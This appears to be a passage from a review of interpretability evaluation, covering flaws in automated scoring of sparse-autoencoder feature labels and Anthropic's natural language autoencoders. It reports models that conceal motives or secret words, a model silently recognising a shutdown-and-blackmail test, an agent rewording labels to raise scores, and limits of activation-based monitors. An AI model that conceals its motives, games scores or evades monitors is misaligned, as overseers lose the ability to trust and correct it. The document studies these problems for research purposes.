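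Chen gave the rule the standard number, which was some advantage. A version that used only the marks in each run scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs from a different model, Gemma, this version was not clearly better than the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks by running the scoring software again.

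There are other such shortcuts besides counting marks. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. Each file in the data OpenAI released with its neuron labels lists the five most strongly activating passages first. Jev, in the table, is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

| Test items | Scorer that reads the label | Rule that ignores the label |
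|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, stored runs for 500 GPT-2 features | 0.838 (language models) | 0.979 ("yes" if the middle token has a mark) |
| Simulation, OpenAI's data for 400 neurons | 0.160 (GPT-4) | 0.227 ("active" throughout the first five passages) |
| Simulation, stored 17-token passages | 0.478 (Jev) | 0.720 ("active" on the middle token) |
| Simulation, 64-token passages cut at random points | 0.331 (Jev) | 0.015 ("active" on one fixed token) |

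These comparisons don't show that the language models were using the shortcuts. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the files. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of a Llama model that had done much of the original scoring changed by only 0.001. The Llama model must have been relying on something else, presumably the label and the text. The evidence on a second scorer, Gemini, is less clear. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, but those passages may have been harder. Even if no scorer took a shortcut, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

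The last row of the table describes a fairer test. For 49 features, Chen cut passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them, and added random passages. With the real labels, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations. With the labels shuffled among the features, the correlation was 0.013. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The labels carried information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation.

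Chen's remedy is to report, beside every score, the best result S of any rule that ignores the label on the same items. The score counts as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > S and score with a shuffled label ≤ S

Jev meets both conditions on the natural passages, since 0.331 is above 0.015 and 0.013 is below it. The stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition. Chen also recommends cutting passages at random points and marking non-activating passages the same way as activating ones, which removes two of the shortcuts.

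Chen says that published rankings of features and autoencoders have not been shown to be wrong. A shortcut that raises every score by the same amount does not change their order. Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the natural ones, and a test planned in advance found no sign that the position of the strongest token had reordered the features. However, that test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a middle-token cue on half of a set of 43 features, the test detected it in none of 200 trials.

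### Random networks and random directions

Even when a scorer relies on the label, a high score may not mean that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models that had learned nothing, because every parameter had been replaced with a random number. The replacement kept the average and spread of each set of parameters. A Llama model then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues about a one-layer model.

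The labels for the random networks could have been accurate. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "Tuesday" always starts out as the same list. A random network scrambles the list, but the result can still be distinctive enough for an autoencoder to find a feature that responds to it. "The word 'Tuesday'" is an accurate label for that feature and deserves a high score. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new list of random numbers, and the scores fell close to chance.

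They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. In bits, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random ones it stayed low, so most features responded to one token or a few. A high average score therefore shows that the labels match the activations, but understanding what a model has learned also requires knowing how many of those labels just name a word.

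In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives the feature's direction. In one version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features, then used each label to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for this version and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder.

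That result is weaker than it first looks. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves a lot of room to learn. If r is the random start and u is a useful direction at right angles to it, training can reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The cosine between d and u is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Detection also depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder could still learn in this version. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So the score distinguishes learned activation patterns from random ones, but it is weak evidence of whether the autoencoder has found the right directions.

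The directions themselves may also be unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Settings that change the score

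Before comparing two autoencoders by their scores, one would want to know how much the scores change when the autoencoder stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. They did this for two language models, with about 250 features in each experiment. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

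ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance in scores between features is 0.01 and the variance in a single feature's score across settings is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation or detection scores, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93. The ICCs for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27, which suggests that its scores depend partly on phrasing. Drawing a new random set of examples changed scores much more. The ICC was slightly negative for simulation and at most 0.18 for detection, so a feature's score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next. For simulation on the smaller model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

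Average scores do not show how much the ranking of features changes from one draw to another. On the smaller model, mean detection scores were between 0.655 and 0.688 for all four sources of text, which included Wikipedia and computer code. But the ten highest-scoring features on one draw had about as little overlap with the ten highest on another as two random sets of ten out of 250, which share 0.4 features on average. Someone who picks the highest-scoring features to steer a model or to show in a paper is picking largely by luck.

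Some changes in scores between sources of text are legitimate, because a feature may respond only to computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, which this kind of specialization can't easily explain. They measured reliability, however, and a reliable score can still be misleading. Chen notes that a shortcut present under every setting adds no variation, so this kind of study can't detect it.

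### Harder wrong answers and human annotations

Random non-activating text rarely exposes a label that is too broad, such as "numbers" for the units-of-measurement feature. One fix is to test labels on sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. A sentence about the year 1987 contains a number but doesn't activate the feature, so it would count against "numbers" but not against "units of measurement". Ma and colleagues report that this method exposes biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad. They also write labels in several parts, so that a polysemantic feature doesn't have to fit a single phrase.

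Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, build the near misses into the score. A language model reads the label and writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that should not. With A for the share of the first group that does activate it and B for the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is

S = 2AB / (A + B)

Invented results for the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" show how a label that is too broad or too narrow lowers the score. With the broad label "the word 'stop'", if 3 in 10 of the first group activate the feature and all of the second group stay inactive, the score is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3 = 0.46. With the narrow label "'stop' after 'don't'", all of the first group activate the feature, but if 4 in 10 of the near misses in the second group use "won't", they activate it too, and the score is 2 × 1 × 0.6 /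 1.6 = 0.75. The narrow label's score drops only if the language model includes "won't" in the near misses, which nothing in the label suggests.

Another fix avoids written labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use images that people have already annotated with attributes, such as whether a bird has a striped belly. They treat each feature as on or off and compare it with the annotations using F₁, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the attribute's images that activate the feature) with the same formula as S.

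An attribute may be split across features, so Klotz and colleagues also score features in combination. Suppose images 1 to 6 show a striped belly. One feature is active on images 1, 2 and 3, and another on 4, 5 and 7. The first has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F₁ is 0.67. The second has an F₁ of 0.44. Together they find five of the six images and wrongly include image 7, which gives an F₁ of 0.83. Among thousands of features, some combination will match by accident, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

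Klotz and colleagues then test whether the match is causal. They use pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or striped belly, and features matched to stripes should switch on when the stripes appear. Of the measures they compared, only their matching score and this test reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the changed images, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. The method works only for annotated attributes, so a feature for anything else gets no credit, however clear it is. It also doesn't test whether a person could use a label.

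### Giving the labels to people

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of the same name to write labels for features. The model proposes several labels for a feature, a second model writes short texts based on each one, and training favours labels whose texts activate the feature strongly. To evaluate the results, three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two texts with similar content, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it, and chose between them. Guessing would give each annotator 25 correct answers on average.

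The three annotators averaged 43.67 out of 50 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's, 37.33 with GPT-5's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default labels, which came from the older GPT-4o-mini. They achieved about 75% of the possible improvement over guessing with SAEExplainer's labels, but only 24% with the default labels. Three annotators are too few for small differences to mean much, but the gap between the best and worst labels is large. This is a reason not to take Neuronpedia's default labels at face value.

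In this study, the machine scores agreed well with people. One such score, generative accuracy, is the share of ten sentences written from a label that activate the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum. On five of the six model layers that He and colleagues tested, it ranked SAEExplainer, Claude, GPT-5 and the default labels in the same order as the annotators did. However, generative accuracy rewards narrow labels. A label that mentions only "stop" after "don't" would score perfectly on EleutherAI's example feature, even though it omits "won't", because all ten sentences written from it would activate the feature. He and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they let the system choose from a larger pool of candidate labels. Generative accuracy rose, but the labels described the feature's effect on the model's output less well.

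In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for a medical search engine, with feature labels such as "kidney stones" and "quality of life". Five medical experts each read 30 pairs of a label and a passage and rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes), whether the feature would be active on the passage. The experts' averaged ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In the other three, the feature was active but the experts had judged it inactive.

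With so few passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. Averaging also tends to cancel individual mistakes, so a single doctor would probably do worse. The features were a favourable sample, because Bouchacourt and Brison drew them from the 60 with the highest machine scores. Each score came from at most six passages, though, so some of the 60 must have scored high by luck, and the sample may have been less favourable than it seems. Across features in general, a language model's predictions from the labels had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the correct answers.

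Two studies differ on whether a language model does better with a written label or with the examples behind it. In *Explanations that Transfer*, a medical study, the model's correlation was 0.44 when it was given labels and 0.31 when it was given activating texts instead. Examples worked better for images in *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.6 predicted which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more strongly. For one model's features on bird photographs, it was right 62.8% of the time with a text label, 66.3% with strongly activating examples, and 73.0% with both strongly and weakly activating examples. The results may differ because fine visual differences are hard to put into words. Model size may also matter, since the medical study used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a small model may make better use of a short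 label than a page of examples. Neither study made the same comparison with people.

### Labels written by experts

In 2023, people wrote better labels than GPT-4. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, found the reverse. They reviewed 50 of Delphi's labels by hand and judged that 19 failed. One label described "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Another used 89 words to list days and times, though 14 would have been enough. Interpretability researchers then wrote labels for 27 features, using Neuronpedia to test their ideas and to see what happened when they amplified a feature. A language model scored these labels alongside Delphi's and those of an automated agent that could run similar experiments.

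| Author of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

One feature strongly suggests that the score is at fault. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and specified that the feature responds to the first word of each, scored 59%. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a reader who applied both correctly could score lower with the expert's label only on non-activating passages that contained "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text. Most of the 38-point difference must therefore come from the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, failing to apply the longer label.

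Detection also doesn't measure how well an explanation describes a feature's effect on the output. For another feature, the expert's explanation that it anticipates a next word related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. If the experts lost 30 points on each of them, that would explain less than 5 points of the 27-point gap between the experts and Delphi.

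The experts may be responsible for some of the rest. Their label for a feature that responds to grammatical words in unusual uses scored 30.5%, well below chance. A label that was merely confusing should have scored near 50%, so this one led the scorer to choose the wrong passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand. They also consider the experts' labels better overall, but they set the criteria themselves, and the experts had written the labels to meet those criteria.

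On a third score, which compares numerical representations of the meaning of labels and passages, the experts nearly caught up with Delphi, scoring 85.9% against 87.5%. This also suggests that the main problem is how the scorer handles long labels, although the results may be close only because the measure is insensitive. Such a score can encourage small changes in wording. On one feature, the agent stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times for a gain of 2 percentage points.

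The comparison did not include the people who would use the labels. The two-text test that He and colleagues gave their annotators could show whether readers predict a feature better from an expert's label or from Delphi's. The experts' labels could well work better, since a person can follow qualifications that a small language model handles poorly. But people also lose track of long qualifications, and for some features readers might still predict more accurately from the short, incomplete label.

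## Translating a model's activations directly into sentences

A label describes one feature across many inputs. But someone investigating a strange answer may want to know everything the model was representing just before it answered. With a sparse autoencoder, that could mean reading 50 labels and working out how they fit together. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a whole activation in a few short paragraphs.

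### From an activation to text and back

An NLA is an autoencoder whose code is a piece of English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from copies of the target model, the language model they want to explain. The target model reads a passage, and a program records its activation h at one token. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with h inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation z of under 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and turns it into a list of numbers ĥ. The error is the squared distance between the two lists:

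‖h − ĥ‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An explanation scores well if the reconstructor can use it to reconstruct h closely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the NLA's average error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

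FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation. Suppose the two activations are (1, 0), from a passage about dogs, and (0, 1), from a passage about bread. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The verbalizer writes "dogs" for the first and "bread" for the second, and the reconstructor turns them into (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14, so the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

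A language model has never had an activation as input, so an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, without any activations, and ask it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. An NLA's first explanations therefore imitate another model's guesses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

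### Why a false explanation can score well

In the example with dogs and bread, suppose the verbalizer swaps its two words, writing "bread" for the passage about dogs and "dogs" for the passage about bread. A reconstructor trained with it will learn to turn "bread" into (0.8, 0.2) and "dogs" into (0.4, 0.8). Every explanation is now false, but the FVE is still 0.72. Any other reversible rewriting of the explanations would also leave the FVE unchanged, just as rotating an ordinary autoencoder's code leaves its error unchanged.

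Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, someone can find the right coat from the words "the black one by the door" even if the coat is navy.

The objective doesn't reward readable text either. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start, and on a penalty for drifting from earlier ways of writing, to keep the text readable. They also checked for hidden codes by shuffling the points in each explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary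 meaning of the words, though that meaning can still be false.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude

Because the objective guarantees so little, the case for NLAs depends on other checks. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Explanations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

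The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the target model. The edit is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because a "mouse" direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had been about to write. A second experiment addresses this problem with an edit that mentioned no particular answer. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. But the behaviour was brittle and did not reproduce on the public version of the model.

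A more convincing case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. The explanations did not have to be accurate in every detail to be useful here, because the researchers could check the data themselves.

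### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Developers often test a model in invented scenarios, and the results may be misleading if the model recognises the scenario as a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns a secret it could use to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

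To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if a language model judged that any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that 16% of responses counted as test-aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

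Since one explanation out of 50 is enough, rare mistakes could add up. If each explanation had a 0.35% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of responses counted as test-aware would be

1 − 0.9965⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the figure for ordinary conversations is low. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it might infer from exam-like material that a test is under way even if the target model did not.

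Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise. A verbalizer that recognised exam-like text would produce the same pattern. In a second experiment, they left the prompts unchanged and added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations. The measure rose, and it fell when they subtracted the direction, even on evaluations where the model wrote nothing about tests. The second experiment is better evidence that the explanations depend on the model's internal state.

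The percentages are still not probabilities. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens examined, out of several thousand, often fell outside the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### How often the explanations are false

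NLA explanations often contain false statements about the passage that the target model was reading. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. About 64% of the claims that the NLA for Opus 4.6 made about a passage's theme were correct, compared with only 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about a specific detail. Most of the false claims were at least related to the topic.

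Given this pattern, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations for themes and give little weight to single details. They trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of nearby tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They also deleted one claim at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual passages were too noisy for a reader to judge from them which claims to believe.

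Checking each claim this way is more informative than giving the whole explanation one score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines faithfulness by whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. The percentages above are for claims about the passage, which are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the text. Claims that the model was planning a rhyme or hiding a mistake can't be checked against the text, and they could be wrong more or less often.

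### An NLA that learned from false statements

In 2026, another group of researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the guesses in its warm start. They trained several NLAs on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the instructions they gave Claude for writing the guesses. For one NLA, they told Claude to make every statement false. When the passage was about a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers used "plausible" to mean true of the passage, not convincing to a reader.

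After training, they generated explanations for 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge every claim that could be checked.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reached almost the same reconstruction accuracy as the ordinary one, but 99.3% of its claims were false. Someone who saw only the final FVEs would have no reason to prefer either. The ordinary NLA's share of true claims also fell by almost two thirds as its reconstruction improved.

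The explanations could still carry information, because even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly and stayed near the topic. The reconstructor can learn from both. The last paragraph of an explanation usually describes the final token, and an NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. A high FVE may therefore depend on a few true words about the end of the passage, while most of what a person reads contributes little. Particular falsehoods may also go with particular topics, which would let the reconstructor use them as a code, as in the example where "bread" meant dogs.

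The same researchers found that NLAs resist some kinds of interference. For another NLA, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, which should have been harder to remove. Only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 did, and neither showed any affection for it. So training removes material that doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not it is true, but it does not reliably replace false statements that help reconstruction with true ones.

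Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and even its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. A larger NLA might recover better from a bad start. Comparing the two models also shows that FVE is a poor measure of truth, since the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite its lower FVE of about 0.61.

### Rewarding true statements

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then added 50 steps in which a language model judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other measures. Applying this reward throughout training, however, made the explanations vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that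 the judge can check against the passage, so claims about the model's reasoning may not have improved as much.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead change what the reconstructor predicts. Under squared error, the best single guess is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation, and different sets of activations can have the same average. For example, if each activation were a single number, one explanation might fit −1 and 1 equally well, while another might fit 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing text that distinguishes them. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation.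 On three families of models, it kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims and bad writing.

### Searching for a hidden motive

Explanations with many false details may still help an investigator who can follow up the leads. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training included invented documents about a study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. According to these documents, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

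The auditors in this test were agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, not people. Each agent could question the model and use tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned that its odd habits were known preferences of reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as SAEs.

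This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the investigations still failed. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, with the idea of a reward model. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well without an NLA. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text produced by NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

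Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the NLA from copies of the misbehaving model. The verbalizer therefore had its own knowledge of the invented documents, and the link to reward models might have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the activation contained, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead.

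### Whether the text adds anything to the input

An explanation of an activation can be accurate but useless if it only repeats what the model was reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which first appeared in 2025, before Anthropic introduced NLAs. They studied two earlier methods that use a language model to describe activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a model's processing without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage.

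Researchers had evaluated both methods on general-knowledge questions. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a control, Li and colleagues gave a copy of the model the same question and the original text, but no activations. On average over six such tasks, the control did as well as LIT or better.

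They then trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This matched LIT on most tasks. A verbalizer could therefore score well by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge, without revealing anything about the knowledge stored in the target model.

A fairer test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented people with a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target model on biographies of these people. In the first set of biographies, the attributes fitted stereotypes that the person's name might suggest. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, the names and attributes were fantasy words.

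| Test with a Llama model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, average of six tasks | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Country of origin, stereotyped | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Country of origin, shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Country of origin, fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT did not keep its score of 0.72 once names no longer gave away the answers. When Li and colleagues gave the verbalizers activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers agreed more with the original, stereotyped facts than with the shuffled ones. If the target model had learned that a man with a Japanese-sounding name came from Brazil, a verbalizer would be more likely to answer "Japan" than "Brazil".

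The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret because, although the target model had learned the fantasy facts, they may not have been easy to recover from the activations the researchers used. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. A reverse test gives clearer evidence that the verbalizer invents answers. Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model, and the verbalizer still produced some of the "correct" answers, which could not have come from the target model.

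Given these results, a fair test needs a baseline that gets the input without the activations, and questions the verbalizer can't answer from its own knowledge. Besides training the target on new facts, Li and colleagues suggest using facts from after the verbalizer's training data ends, or inputs on which the verbalizer and the target would give different answers. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, that is a sign it is reading them.

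Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five tasks they used to track an NLA's progress. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that had learned to conceal a secret word, then had NLAs describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. In similar models used by Bazzani and Mossing, the secrets were ordinary words such as "moon" and "ship". This kind of test therefore shows that an NLA can identify a familiar concept, but not that it can convey a fact that is new to it.

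Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, either from the text itself or from NLA explanations of a few activations. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question. This suggests that the activations contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the information in the input.

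A transcript does not show how a model would have behaved under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a language model used the NLA explanation to judge whether the mark had caused the error. These judgments became more accurate over the first 100 steps of the NLA's training but did not improve afterwards. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about how a model would behave under other conditions.

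### Monitoring and human readers

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on translating activations into text, but that its interpretability team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic uses them partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so there is less for a monitor to find in its written text.

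The compute required is another limit. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This made it easier to notice when Qwen had invented a result, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage, but harder to find secret words, which showed up mostly at the start of the model's turn. Monitoring averages to save compute will therefore catch some problems better than others.

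There is much less evidence about how people read these explanations. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, the only human judges were the authors themselves. Two of them graded 186 explanations for references to testing and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time, and two graded 22 audit reports. Bazzani and Mossing used language models as judges. Neither group tested whether outside readers understand the explanations, trust them more because they are fluent, or can tell their true claims from false ones.

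Researchers would need to change the tests they use for features to fill this gap. A reader could see an explanation and choose which of two passages it came from, but false details might not affect the score. Someone whose explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* would correctly choose the passage on Korean history, even though that passage never mentions the work. A better test would ask readers which individual claims they believe, without showing them the passage, and then check those claims against the text.

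## How readers take more from an explanation than it says

Readers can draw a false conclusion from a true explanation. Suppose the label "stroke thickness" correctly describes every image on a page of examples. A reader may also assume things that are not in the explanation: that the label fits other images, that the feature responds to all thick strokes, or that the model uses thickness to make its decision.

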